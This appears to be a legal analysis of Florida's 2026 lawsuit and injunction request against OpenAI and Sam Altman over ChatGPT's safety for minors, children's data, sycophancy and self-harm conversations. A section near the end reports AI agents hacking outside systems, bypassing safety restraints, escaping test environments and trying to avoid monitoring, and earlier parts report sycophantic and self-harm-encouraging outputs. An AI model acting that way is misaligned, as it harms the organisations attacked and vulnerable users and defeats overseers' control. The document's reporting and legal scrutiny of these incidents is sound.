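The system OpenAI described in January divided users at 18 and also had no separate step for identifying and removing children under 13. A nine-year-old whom it correctly recognised as a minor might have received the version designed for teenagers. That version is safer than the adult one, but giving it to a nine-year-old does not address the count on children's data.

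Paragraph 75 contradicts itself. Florida first alleges that ChatGPT lacks controls that would let parents receive warnings, then describes the September 2025 controls, which include alerts to parents. The rest of the paragraph is accurate: linking accounts is voluntary, alerts go out only in limited situations, and parents cannot see what a child has told ChatGPT.

These errors may not weaken Florida's case much. In its first count, the state accuses OpenAI of offering ChatGPT without "adequate" age verification and, separately, without "any". If a judge decides that age prediction counts as a check, the state can still argue that the check was inadequate.

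### The rules for conversations about self-harm

OpenAI uses age checks to determine which version of ChatGPT a person gets and written rules to set how it should respond. Raine's family alleges in its amended complaint that OpenAI loosened the rules on self-harm twice, in May 2024 and February 2025. Florida does not make this argument and cites only the family's original complaint of August 2025.

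This is a missed opportunity because the wording of these rules, which OpenAI publishes as the Model Spec, is easier to check than an anonymous account of a meeting. Florida also alleges in paragraph 23 that the OpenAI Foundation is responsible for publishing them, so an argument about the rules would give the state a reason to keep the nonprofit in the case. The state otherwise has trouble connecting the nonprofit to the design of ChatGPT.

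OpenAI later tightened its approach for minors. When it released parental controls in September 2025, its list of restricted content did not mention self-harm. "Depictions of self-harm" appeared on the list for age prediction in January 2026, a year and eight months after the first alleged change. By then OpenAI had also added principles for users under 18 to the Model Spec.

The later restrictions do not prove that the earlier rules were reckless, since a ban on depictions of self-harm is compatible with a supportive conversation. But if OpenAI loosened its rules for everyone before it could reliably tell who was a child, Florida could fairly ask whether anyone considered how the change would affect teenagers, and ask to see the internal discussion behind each revision.

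### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers on 18 August 2026, eleven weeks after Florida sued. It automatically includes people who say they are 13 to 17 and those whom age prediction places under 18. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the model should not use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. They also get reminders to take breaks and homework help that steers them towards working out the answer.

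Several of these changes correspond to Florida's complaints about ChatGPT's imitation of emotion and its effect on learning. OpenAI also extended its parent alerts to some situations involving eating disorders. A year earlier, researchers posing as a 13-year-old girl fixated on her weight had reported that ChatGPT gave them dangerous advice.

Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Associated Press that the aim was to make ChatGPT safe "even if you don't use parental controls". That is close to the standard in the LinkedIn post, and it amounts to an admission that a voluntary link between accounts is not enough. OpenAI added tests for users under 18 to its system cards, covering areas such as self-harm, violence and sexual content, so outsiders can now see more of how its models perform for this group.

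Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, argued that teenagers without a safe version of ChatGPT would turn to less safe models (Axios, *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). This is a reasonable argument against a ban, since other chatbots have done worse than ChatGPT in some tests, but it is a weaker defence of the years when OpenAI had no such version. Florida was not persuaded, and on 28 September it asked the court to keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026).

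### Altman's case for learning from use

OpenAI could explain this history with an argument Altman made at the TED2025 conference, on the day Raine died. Asked about safety, he said the company learns to build safe systems by releasing them to the public and improving them step by step while "the stakes are relatively low". In paragraph 170, Florida introduces this as a preference for deployment over guardrails. The quotation, which starts with Altman saying that "you have to care about it" all along, doesn't support that reading.

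Some problems are hard to find before release. OpenAI's own checks missed the flattery in the April 2025 update, but users noticed it within days. Age prediction also needs real users, because OpenAI has to learn which signals distinguish teenagers from adults.

The argument is much weaker for risks that OpenAI already knew about. Its own rules allowed teenagers to use ChatGPT, so it did not have to release anything to learn that they would. It had known since 2023 that an early version of GPT-4 could encourage self-harm. Building a setting that lets parents turn off memory or block late-night use does not require learning anything new about how people behave.

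The stakes were not obviously low, because ChatGPT already had more than 100 million weekly users in April 2024, before GPT-4o came out, so even rare failures could do a lot of harm. Altman probably meant that the stakes were low compared with those of some future, far more powerful AI, which may be true.

OpenAI released parental controls less than five weeks after the Raine lawsuit was filed, which is awkward for the company. If it built them in that time, it could have done so years earlier. If it started long before, the lawsuit did not prompt the work, but OpenAI then has to explain why the controls took so long.

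Privacy concerns, rather than growth, may explain some of the delay in age prediction. Estimating everyone's age means analysing how adults use ChatGPT too, and Altman acknowledged that asking for identification compromises privacy. Privacy is a poor explanation for the delay in parental controls, because families choose to use them. OpenAI's product plans from 2023 and 2024 should show whether anyone proposed these controls earlier and why the company waited.

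## What Florida must prove and how OpenAI defends itself

If OpenAI delayed safeguards to grow, that alone did not break the law. Florida has to connect the delay to something its law forbids, such as deceiving consumers, injuring people through carelessness or supplying a defective product.

The Florida Attorney General's Office makes that connection in four parts of the complaint. In paragraph 177(g), it calls offering ChatGPT "without adequate safety testing" an unfair practice. In paragraph 209(d), it alleges that OpenAI falsely claimed to test adequately. It cites the GPT-4o launch as an example of gross negligence in paragraph 254, and argues in paragraphs 270–272 that a safer design was available. Florida does not have to prove greed for any of these. Evidence of motive, such as Greg Brockman's diary, may help show what OpenAI knew and could affect punitive damages, but the state could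 win on all four points without the diary, and having it does not guarantee a win on any of them.

By early December 2026 there was no public report of a motion to dismiss Florida's own suit. The best guides to the likely defence are OpenAI's motions in the federal lawsuits over the Florida State University shooting and a 2025 ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. Anne Conway, a federal judge in Orlando, let product liability and other claims go ahead, but at that stage she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. No jury decided whether they were, because the parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026 (Rinkerman, 2026, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*). Conway's ruling does not bind the court in Highlands County.

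### Unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices

Florida takes its definition of an unfair practice under FDUTPA from a 2003 Florida Supreme Court decision. The practice must offend established public policy and be immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers. The complaint also cites a more precise test from a 2014 appeal involving Porsche. Under that test, the injury must be substantial, consumers must have had no reasonable way to avoid it, and the practice's benefits must not outweigh it.

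The April 2025 update fits this legal test better than the GPT-4o launch does. OpenAI has admitted that none of the tests it used to approve the update tracked sycophancy, the problem users then encountered. The rushed tests before the May 2024 launch dealt mainly with hacking, pathogens and other catastrophic risks. OpenAI will no doubt point to the many people ChatGPT helps, but a court would weigh the benefits of the practice Florida is challenging. The company would have to explain what consumers gained from a release that hadn't been tested for sycophancy, and earlier access to a better model is a smaller benefit than ChatGPT as a whole.

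Under the decision Florida cites, a contract is unconscionable if one side had no meaningful choice and the terms unreasonably favour the other. Florida can easily argue the first point, since nobody, least of all a child, negotiates with OpenAI before opening an account. On the second, the state alleges only that OpenAI misled people about safety and failed to build adequate safeguards, and neither is a contract term. Florida could have challenged the rules against bypassing safeguards, which OpenAI now uses against Adam Raine's family. As written, the unconscionability claim is probably the weakest of the FDUTPA counts.

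The test for deception is whether a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. Florida does not have to show that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone. The test's wording also does not require Florida to link a statement to a particular death, so deception is much easier to prove than the injury claims. But "built with safety in mind" is vague, and a reasonable parent may not take it as a promise of any specific protection.

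Florida quotes no marketing claim about testing, but it could use Lindsey Held's denial to The Washington Post that OpenAI had cut corners. OpenAI would answer that a remark to a reporter is not an advertisement.

Florida also argues that ChatGPT's use of "I" and emotional language is deceptive because it falsely suggests human characteristics. Many users know they are talking to software. The Drexel research on companion apps found that this knowledge did not protect people from grief or guilt, which supports a claim of unfair design but undermines a claim of deception.

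### Children's data and "actual knowledge"

A company also violates FDUTPA if it breaks another law against unfair or deceptive practices. Florida uses this rule to base a claim on COPPA, the federal law on children's data. COPPA applies to online services aimed at children under 13 and to any other service whose operator has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting personal information from a child. ChatGPT is aimed at a general audience, so the claim will probably depend on whether OpenAI had that knowledge.

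The state alleges, on information and belief, that OpenAI has actual knowledge that children under 13 use ChatGPT and that they can enter false birth dates. Knowing that some users are children is different from knowing that a particular user is a child. The phone data that Maheux and colleagues collected shows that young children use ChatGPT, but not that OpenAI could identify them. Age prediction may not help Florida either, since the system only separated users under 18 from adults. Better evidence would be accounts whose users had told ChatGPT they were nine or ten and whose data OpenAI had kept.

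If Florida can prove knowledge, the rest of the count looks easier to prove. COPPA requires an operator to notify parents, obtain their verifiable consent before collecting a child's information, and let them review it and stop its use. The operator must also keep the information secure and not demand more than an activity needs. Florida alleges that OpenAI starts collecting data as soon as a visitor begins typing, even without an account, which would leave almost no chance to get a parent's consent first.

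### How penalties could add up

FDUTPA allows a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. A violation is willful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so Florida can seek penalties without proving that OpenAI intended to mislead the public.

OpenAI's published warnings about self-harm and dependence help Florida's case because they show that the company knew about these risks. But the state must also show that OpenAI should have recognised, given what it knew, that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

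The total depends mostly on what counts as one violation. Suppose 20,000 children under 13 in Florida used ChatGPT, a number consistent with the state's allegation of "tens of thousands". If the court counted each child once and imposed the maximum, the penalty would be 20,000 × $10,000, or $200 million. Other ways of counting give very different results:

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
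|---|---|---|
| Each of the three main safety statements | 3 | $30,000 |
| Each child under 13, once | 20,000 | $200 million |
| Each child under 13, on five occasions | 100,000 | $1 billion |

These are illustrations, not forecasts. It is unclear how a court would count, and the court could set a penalty below the maximum. The complaint also asks for triple damages and for OpenAI to give up profits and repay consumers, but the state has not said how much it wants for any of these.

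### Negligence and conscious disregard

To prove ordinary negligence, Florida must show that the defendants owed a duty of care, failed to meet it, and thereby caused foreseeable harm. Florida alleges unsafe design, inadequate testing and missing warnings. To establish causation, it must show that the failure contributed substantially to the injury and that the two are connected closely enough for the law to hold the company responsible.

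Evidence of a rushed launch is not enough on its own. In Joshua Enneking's case, the failure may be that nobody received an alert. In the university shooting, it may be that ChatGPT treated each question separately. Florida would need to show that a careful company would have built safeguards against these failures by 2025, and that they would probably have made a difference. OpenAI has already argued in the Raine case that Raine's suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT, and it is likely to look for similar evidence about Floridians.

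Gross negligence requires much more. Florida alleges that the defendants showed "conscious disregard or indifference" to people's lives and safety, and that Altman personally pushed GPT-4o out without sufficient review. But the same paragraph of the complaint alleges that the defendants were aware of the danger "or should have been". A company that merely should have known about a danger was careless, but it is hard to see how it could have consciously disregarded it.

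GPT-4o is also an awkward example for Florida. OpenAI planned to fall back on an earlier model if the tests went badly. That plan covered only catastrophic risks, but it suggests that company leaders had thought about what might go wrong. If the reporting is right, a better example would be OpenAI's decision in spring 2025 to keep a sycophantic version as the default after Altman had acknowledged the problem.

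The count also matters because Florida reserves the right to seek punitive damages on it. Rinkerman notes that courts have awarded them in product cases where a company knew about an increased risk and failed to do adequate safety studies, which is close to Florida's theory. The state would still need to prove what OpenAI knew about the risk to users in distress, and Jan Leike's complaints about long-term research do not establish that.

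### Defective design and missing warnings

Under strict liability, a supplier can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. Florida argues first that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, because people do not expect a chatbot to "proactively" suggest self-harm or violence. The argument fits the *Fake Friend* tests, in which many harmful answers came with offers to continue, but it fits the university shooting less well, because Phoenix Ikner asked most of the questions the state describes.

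The other design argument weighs ChatGPT's risks against its benefits. Florida is mistaken to include Altman's warnings about human extinction. Nobody claims that the ChatGPT available to Floridians in 2025 could have caused it, and raising it distracts from risks the state can document.

Florida also has to identify a safer design. In paragraph 271 it proposes the same chatbot without the harmful features, and in paragraph 272 it says OpenAI should have listened to its scientists, done safety testing and kept its research teams. Testing and research might lead to a safer design, but a jury would need an actual design to compare with ChatGPT.

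Florida could point to several alternatives in the evidence. OpenAI could have turned off memory for minors by default or built parental alerts earlier. According to the Raine family's lawyers, OpenAI also instructed ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm until it dropped that rule in May 2024, and it could have kept the rule. This alternative has a clear advantage for Florida because OpenAI could not easily call a rule it had already used impractical, though it could argue that refusing to talk leaves a suicidal person worse off. The improved GPT-5 of October 2025 is a weaker comparison because OpenAI may not have known how to build it in 2024.

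For the warning count, Florida must show that OpenAI failed to warn adequately about known hazards and that this failure caused harm. In *Garcia*, the mother alleged that she would have kept her son off the app had she known the dangers. Rinkerman explains that Conway found this sufficient for the claim to proceed. Florida's warning count cites no such parent and asserts causation only in general terms. A warning could have helped a parent decide whether to allow ChatGPT, but it is hard to imagine a warning that would have stopped a gunman.

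### Fraud and public nuisance

The fraud count is against OpenAI alone. Florida must prove that OpenAI made a false statement about something important in order to induce people to act, that people relied on the statement, and that they were harmed as a result. Ordinarily, it must also prove that OpenAI knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. Florida pleads that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers. Proving that OpenAI should have known may be enough for FDUTPA penalties but probably not for fraud.

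Reliance is a bigger gap in the count. The state says Floridians used ChatGPT because they believed it was safe, but it names no parent who read the LinkedIn post and let a child use ChatGPT because of it. The state must also show that the post, which is undated, appeared before the injury it supposedly caused. The deception count covers much of the same conduct without these problems.

Public nuisance is much broader. Florida defines it as any annoyance to the community or harm to public health, and bases the count on the conduct described in the other nine counts. The claim appeals to the state because a court can order defendants to *abate* a nuisance, meaning to end it and possibly pay for the clean-up. Florida could therefore seek money for a statewide problem without proving each injury separately.

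OpenAI can answer that conversations between a person and a chatbot are private, and that many separate injuries do not together violate a public right. A school shooting is clearly a public harm, but dependence and weaker critical thinking are harder to describe that way. Florida says the nuisance has imposed "severe economic costs" but gives no figure in this count.

### When Altman would be personally liable

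To hold Altman personally liable, Florida has to show that he took part in the unlawful conduct himself, because a chief executive is not liable for everything his company does. The state alleges that he actively participated in "creating, directing, delivering, or approving" that conduct. The easiest act to prove is his remark that GPT-5 was like having a team of PhD-level experts in your pocket, since he made it in public, but that boast about the model's ability had little to do with children's safety.

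The evidence on Altman's safety decisions is mixed. Mira Murati's sworn account of the GPT-4 Turbo review is much better supported than the claim that he overruled staff on GPT-4o, but nobody has connected that review to an injured user. A message in which Altman approved a release after reading a specific warning about vulnerable users would help this part of Florida's case more than any number of colleagues calling him dishonest.

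He can also argue that a Florida court has no power over him because he lives in California. The two founders of Character Technologies made this argument in *Garcia*. Conway denied their motion but gave them 90 days to file it again. She also let Garcia investigate whether the company was their "alter ego", so closely identified with them that its connections to Florida counted as theirs. Rinkerman reports that Conway pointed to allegations that the founders had personally designed much of the model and later left behind a "shell of a company". In August 2025 they were still arguing that they had no connection to the state, according to *Individual Defendants Push Jurisdiction Flaws In AI Product Liability Suit* (Mealey's, 2025).

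That theory would be difficult to apply to Altman, because OpenAI is a large operating company that nobody describes as a shell. Florida instead alleges that he personally directed conduct that reached the state. Other plaintiffs are also pursuing Altman personally, including Elizabeth Mall, whose *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), filed in July over the university shooting, names him as a defendant.

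OpenAI's operating companies have a much weaker objection to jurisdiction than the OpenAI Foundation, because they supply ChatGPT to millions of Floridians and sell subscriptions in the state. Florida's case for jurisdiction over the Foundation depends on its role in governing the group and publishing the rules for ChatGPT's behaviour.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict product liability applies only to products, so OpenAI could defeat two counts by persuading the court that ChatGPT is not a product. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three separate suits over the university shooting, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product, much less a defective one.

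Courts generally do not treat ideas and words as products. In 2002, a federal court in Connecticut rejected a product liability claim over the video game *Mortal Kombat*, which a mother blamed for her son's death, because the alleged harm came from the game's content. But in 2022, a Florida trial court ruled that the Lyft app was a product in a case brought by someone a Lyft driver had hit, because that claim concerned a defect in the app. Conway followed the same distinction in *Garcia*, treating Character.AI as a product as long as the defect was in the app's design, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?* (2025).

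Under this approach, Florida has a strong argument about weak age checks, missing alerts and a memory feature that is on by default. Sycophancy is harder to classify. OpenAI produces it through training, which seems like design, but users experience it only as words. A judge could reasonably decide either way, and much of the state's case about GPT-4o depends on that decision.

Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the shooting, also points out in *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, case 4:26-cv-222 in the Northern District of Florida, that OpenAI itself calls ChatGPT a product. That is a good debating point, but software firms often use the word loosely to describe their services. A ruling that ChatGPT is not a product would not end Florida's suit, because FDUTPA covers services as well as goods.

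### Does the First Amendment protect ChatGPT's answers?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict or punish speech. In *Garcia*, Character Technologies compared its chatbot to the music, films and games whose makers had defeated earlier lawsuits over suicides. The company also argued that liability would violate the rights of millions of users, as Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* reported.

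Conway wrote that the company had not explained why a language model's output should count as speech, according to Courthouse News. But she said only that she was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech "at this stage", and she let the company assert its users' right to receive it, according to the Free Speech Center. Goldman also stresses the qualifier in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, and describes the judge as uncomfortable with the legal questions. The free-speech group FIRE argued in a brief that the ruling broke with a long tradition of protecting new forms of expression. The ruling helps Florida, but it left open whether a language model's output is speech.

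The First Amendment defence could be stronger against Florida than against a grieving parent. When a state asks a court to control what a chatbot may write, the government is restricting speech, which is the amendment's central concern. Florida is safest where it challenges something other than the chatbot's answers, such as collecting children's data, skipping tests or making false claims in advertisements. The widow in the shooting case has similarly told the court that free speech cannot shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

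### Crimes by other people

OpenAI says it is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime. In its September motion in one of the shooting cases, it also argued that it had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, Law360 reported. This is a strong defence if the case is about single answers, since a library would not be liable for lending an attacker a book about guns.

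Joshi replies that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to pass dangerous conversations to a human, who could then have decided whether to call the police. She also accuses the company of "negligent entrustment", a claim usually made against people who hand something dangerous to a child or another person unfit to use it. She argues that OpenAI was careless to leave Ikner's account open when it could have suspended or restricted it. Florida has not brought a negligent entrustment claim. A person who read one user's questions over several months might well become worried, but Joshi still has to show that OpenAI had a legal duty to monitor users' questions in that way.

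OpenAI's 2023 warning that GPT-4 might give advice on crimes shows that the company could foresee misuse in general, but that may not be enough to make one man's attack foreseeable. The defence also does not apply to the claims about children's data, advertising or dependence.

Uthmeier has meanwhile pushed for a new law that would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring on companies whose chatbots participate in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. Legislators often add penalties for conduct that is already unlawful, so the proposal would be weak evidence if OpenAI cited it to argue that current law does not reach the company.

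### Federal protections for online services

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. For example, it protects social networks from many claims over their users' posts. Joshi tried to rebut this defence in her complaint, before OpenAI had raised it. She argued that ChatGPT generates its own content, according to Agraz (2026), in *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT in Deadly Florida State University*.

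This seems right for most of the exchanges Florida describes. A reply composed for one user is very different from a post by another, although OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT learned from text other people wrote. *Garcia* offers little guidance because Character Technologies relied mainly on free speech and product law. Section 230 would also be a poor defence against claims about OpenAI's advertisements, since the company wrote them itself.

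OpenAI may also argue that COPPA overrides the state's claim about children's data. The federal judge who returned the suit to state court in September found that "complete preemption" did not apply, Mealey's reported. Complete preemption means that federal law takes over a subject so fully that a state claim becomes a federal one. OpenAI can still raise the ordinary defence in Highlands County that a state rule conflicts with a federal one. Florida's best reply is that it wants OpenAI to follow the same rules as COPPA, so a company could obey both laws at once.

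## The dispute over the court and the request for a temporary injunction

Florida and OpenAI spent the summer of 2026 arguing over which court should hear the case. Florida won that argument, and on 28 September it asked the state court to restrain OpenAI before any trial. Some of its requests, such as limits on collecting children's data, follow from the June lawsuit. The most ambitious request, a halt to new AI models without independent safeguards, rests largely on incidents in which AI systems broke into other organisations' computers. Those incidents may be a good reason to worry about OpenAI, but they provide little evidence that it put growth ahead of children's safety.

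### Why OpenAI wanted a federal court

A company sued in state court can move the case to federal court if the case could have been filed there originally. The usual ground is that the two sides are citizens of different states, but OpenAI could not use it because federal law does not treat a state as a citizen. OpenAI therefore had to show that Florida's claims raised a question of federal law, and it pointed to the count that uses COPPA as its standard, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026).

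Cannon, whom Donald Trump appointed in 2020, is best known for dismissing the criminal case against him over classified documents. On 10 July, Florida asked her to return its lawsuit to Highlands County. The state repeated that it was making no federal claim, and said the alleged COPPA breaches were only one of several theories behind its consumer-protection claims. It also asked that OpenAI pay its legal costs from the move to federal court. According to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026), the state called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous" and accused the company of trying to delay the case.

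"Frivolous" was too strong, because a judge can hardly decide the count on children's data without interpreting COPPA, even though most of the ten counts have nothing to do with that law. But the US Supreme Court has long held that the need to interpret a federal law is not enough to bring a state claim into federal court. In *Merrell Dow v. Thompson* (1986), families sued a drug company under state law and cited its alleged breach of federal labelling rules as evidence of negligence. The Court held that the case belonged in a state court. Under *Grable* (2005), a federal court can hear a state claim that depends on a disputed federal issue, but only if the issue matters to the federal system as a whole. Whether OpenAI knew it had users under 13 is mostly a question about one company, so it may not meet that test.

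By 10 September, Cannon had sent the case against OpenAI and Altman back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). According to Mealey's, she concluded that she had no jurisdiction over state consumer-protection claims based on a breach of federal law. Federal law generally bars appeals against this kind of order, so OpenAI probably cannot get it reversed.

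The ruling means a local jury may decide the case, which OpenAI had been fighting to avoid, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. It may also help other states. COPPA lets a state attorney general sue under it directly, but only in federal court. A state that copies Florida can use the same standard and argue that its case should stay in its own courts. The ruling has no bearing on whether ChatGPT is dangerous or OpenAI broke the law.

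### What Florida asked for in September

A temporary injunction restrains a party while a case is undecided. *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) described the request as an emergency, but Walker and Lotz (2026) corrected their article, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, on this point. The difference matters to OpenAI because a judge can sometimes issue an emergency order before hearing from the other side.

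Uthmeier summarised his demands in a video: "Stop calling it safe. Stop pretending it's human. Stop selling it to kids." The motion asks for more than this, and Stan describes six requests. According to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*, Florida wants the restriction on new models to apply to Altman as well as the company.

| What Florida wants before trial | Did it seek this specific order in June? | Connection to the June claims |
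|---|---|---|
| No new AI models without independent safety guardrails | No | Weak, because the claims concern ChatGPT as sold in Florida |
| No ChatGPT for minors in Florida | No | Close, but a ban goes further than better safeguards |
| No data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards | Yes | Direct |
| No misrepresentation of ChatGPT's safety, reliability or accuracy | Yes | Direct |
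| Limits on human-like behaviour, including first-person language | No | Close, because Florida had called this behaviour deceptive |
| No prolonging of conversations to keep users engaged | No | Close, because Florida had blamed the design for dependence |

The middle column relies partly on *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, in which the privacy group EPIC listed the orders the state sought in June. Florida had also asked the court to make OpenAI comply with FDUTPA, a request broad enough to cover some of the newer ones.

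The proposed ban on minors came less than six weeks after OpenAI launched its version of ChatGPT for teenagers, but Florida's evidence on this point predates that product. In its motion, Florida quotes researchers who tested ChatGPT as saying, "Oh my Lord, there are no guardrails." The quote is from Imran Ahmed, the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, who was describing the group's *Fake Friend* tests of summer 2025. OpenAI introduced most of its safeguards for teenagers after those tests. A judge deciding whether to act before trial needs to know what happens to a 13-year-old who uses ChatGPT now, though old tests can still prove past harm. Florida could easily have repeated the tests on the new version.

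A ban would also be hard to carry out, because age prediction alone could not reliably exclude every minor in Florida. OpenAI would have to ask adults for identification too.

### From harmful conversations to agents out of control

In June, Florida's case was about what ChatGPT wrote to people. In September, the state added a different danger, the behaviour of AI agents. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using software and websites with little supervision.

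The incidents Florida cites include a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an attack on RubyGems, a service that distributes code. OpenAI's agents also tried to hack US government websites, and one got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Walker and Lotz reported that in several cases OpenAI itself has said its models bypassed safety restraints while completing tasks. According to Sutton, Florida says some of the intrusions happened without OpenAI's knowledge.

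Florida also cites an Axios report published two days before the state filed the motion. Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour, such as agents getting out of closed test environments or trying to avoid monitoring. The public had known of only dozens. Walker and Lotz noted that the larger number covers two companies, that the incidents vary in severity, and that most of those investigated so far are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

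These serious failures support Uthmeier's argument that OpenAI can't properly regulate its own technology, especially if outsiders sometimes noticed a problem first. But the victims were companies and public bodies, not children or distressed users, and none of the incidents described involved a conversation with a teenager. A company could lose control of an agent and still have excellent safeguards for suicidal users, and vice versa.

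The incidents are also weak evidence of motive. The Alabama Attorney General, Steve Marshall, is investigating whether OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe broke his state's consumer-protection law. Only unwillingness fits Florida's central charge. An agent may escape its restrictions because nobody yet knows how to prevent it, which is more plausible given that Anthropic is investigating similar behaviour. Both companies may also have moved too fast because they were competing with each other. To show that OpenAI did so, Florida would need evidence from inside the company, such as a warning about a particular agent that managers overruled to meet a launch date.

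The new evidence makes Florida's June allegation that OpenAI left Jan Leike's Superalignment team short of computing power more relevant. The team's work is much closer to the problem of agents that ignore their restrictions than to the harms Florida described in June. If the allegation is true, the state can ask whether the shortage led to the 2026 incidents. Nobody has shown that it did, and OpenAI dissolved the team two years before they happened. But this would be a better use of Leike's email than Florida made of it in June.

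### Altman's words as an argument for the order

Florida argues that OpenAI has already agreed with it, because company leaders had publicly called for slower AI development. The motion claims that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast," a reference to the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus has his crew tie him up so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Uthmeier said Altman could join the request if he had meant what he said.

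This is effective rhetoric, and it may have some legal value. Altman's statements can help show that he considers the danger real, which makes it awkward for his lawyers to call the state's fears exaggerated. But supporting a slowdown for everyone is different from accepting a court order against one company. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, made this point when he told Axios that the company wanted policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". He also said that AI safety "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves".

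Pusateri's answer is reasonable, because halting OpenAI alone would leave its competitors free to build the same systems, perhaps less carefully. But Pusateri also comes close to conceding part of Florida's account. If OpenAI will slow down only when its rivals have to, competition influences how cautious it is willing to be.

OpenAI had just taken a similar step voluntarily, announcing that it was pausing training on its most capable models until it had more safeguards and "alignment improvements" in place. That makes an order seem less urgent. Florida can answer that OpenAI alone decides when the pause ends, while the state wants someone independent to decide.

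### Would Florida meet the test?

A Florida court normally asks four questions before granting a temporary injunction:

1. Is the plaintiff substantially likely to win at trial?
2. Would it suffer irreparable harm without the order?
3. Would other remedies, such as damages, be inadequate?
4. Would the order serve the public interest?

The state has some advantages over a private plaintiff. FDUTPA expressly lets the attorney general seek injunctions, and Florida courts have often presumed irreparable harm when a statute gives the government that power. A judge can also excuse the state from posting the bond that a private plaintiff must post to cover the defendant's losses if the order proves wrong.

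Florida still needs evidence, because much of its complaint consists of allegations on information and belief. Press reports are weaker evidence than sworn testimony, so the incidents OpenAI has acknowledged are more useful to the state than the Axios figure. Timing is also a difficulty, since Florida waited almost four months after suing to request a temporary injunction. The case's time in federal court explains part of the delay, and some of the evidence was new, but Florida had alleged the dangers to children in its original complaint.

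The request about children's data is probably the strongest. A company cannot easily undo training a model on a child's conversations, and money would not restore the child's privacy. Ordering OpenAI to follow a standard it says it already respects would also place little burden on the company. Florida's main problem is proving that OpenAI knew particular users were under 13.

The request about safety claims is also fairly modest, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. A judge would still need to specify which claims OpenAI must drop. An order against calling ChatGPT "safe" is clear enough, but one against misrepresenting its "reliability" could lead to prolonged disputes over individual sentences.

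Keeping minors off ChatGPT raises harder questions. If the chatbot encourages one teenager to attempt suicide, damages awarded later would not be adequate. But most teenagers who use it are not in danger, and the judge would have to consider what they would lose and whether they would move to a worse chatbot. A temporary injunction is also supposed to preserve the existing situation until trial, and a ban would change it for every teenage user in the state before Florida had proved its case.

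The limits on first-person language are the most vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders that forbid speech before a trial. OpenAI could make ChatGPT write "this program cannot help" instead of "I cannot help", but the change would probably not protect people who already know they are talking to software. Florida has a better case against prompts that prolong conversations, because it can present them as a design choice that measurably affects use.

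### Can a Florida judge stop research in California?

The Florida Attorney General's Office bases jurisdiction in its complaint on the state's long-arm statute, which lets Florida courts hear certain claims against outsiders who do business or cause injury in the state. That should be enough for claims about the sale of ChatGPT to Floridians. A court that has power over a company can also order it to act outside the state, so the location of OpenAI's offices does not determine whether a Florida court can issue the injunction.

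The order is hard to connect to the claims. A state court can generally hear claims against a company based elsewhere only if they relate to what the company does in that state. Training a new model in California, before anyone in Florida can use it, has a much weaker connection to Florida than selling a subscription in Miami. In its complaint, Florida describes its aim as stopping practices "in the State of Florida". OpenAI can also argue that one state may not control an industry that operates across the country, though the Supreme Court has made that argument harder to win in recent years.

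Florida has already lost one dispute about jurisdiction over a California technology company. In November 2024, a federal judge ruled that a federal court in Florida could not hear most of the state's child-privacy suit against Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida AG Unable to Shift Meta Child Privacy Case to Home Turf* (2024). The judge was Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who later presided over the Musk trial. Her decision does not bind the court in Highlands County, but OpenAI's lawyers will probably cite it.

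A narrower order would avoid much of this trouble. The judge could bar OpenAI from releasing a new model to users in Florida until an independent reviewer had examined it. That would fit the consumer-protection claims and address the complaint about inadequate testing. But it would do little about agents that escape while OpenAI is still developing or testing them, and Florida uses those incidents to justify the request.

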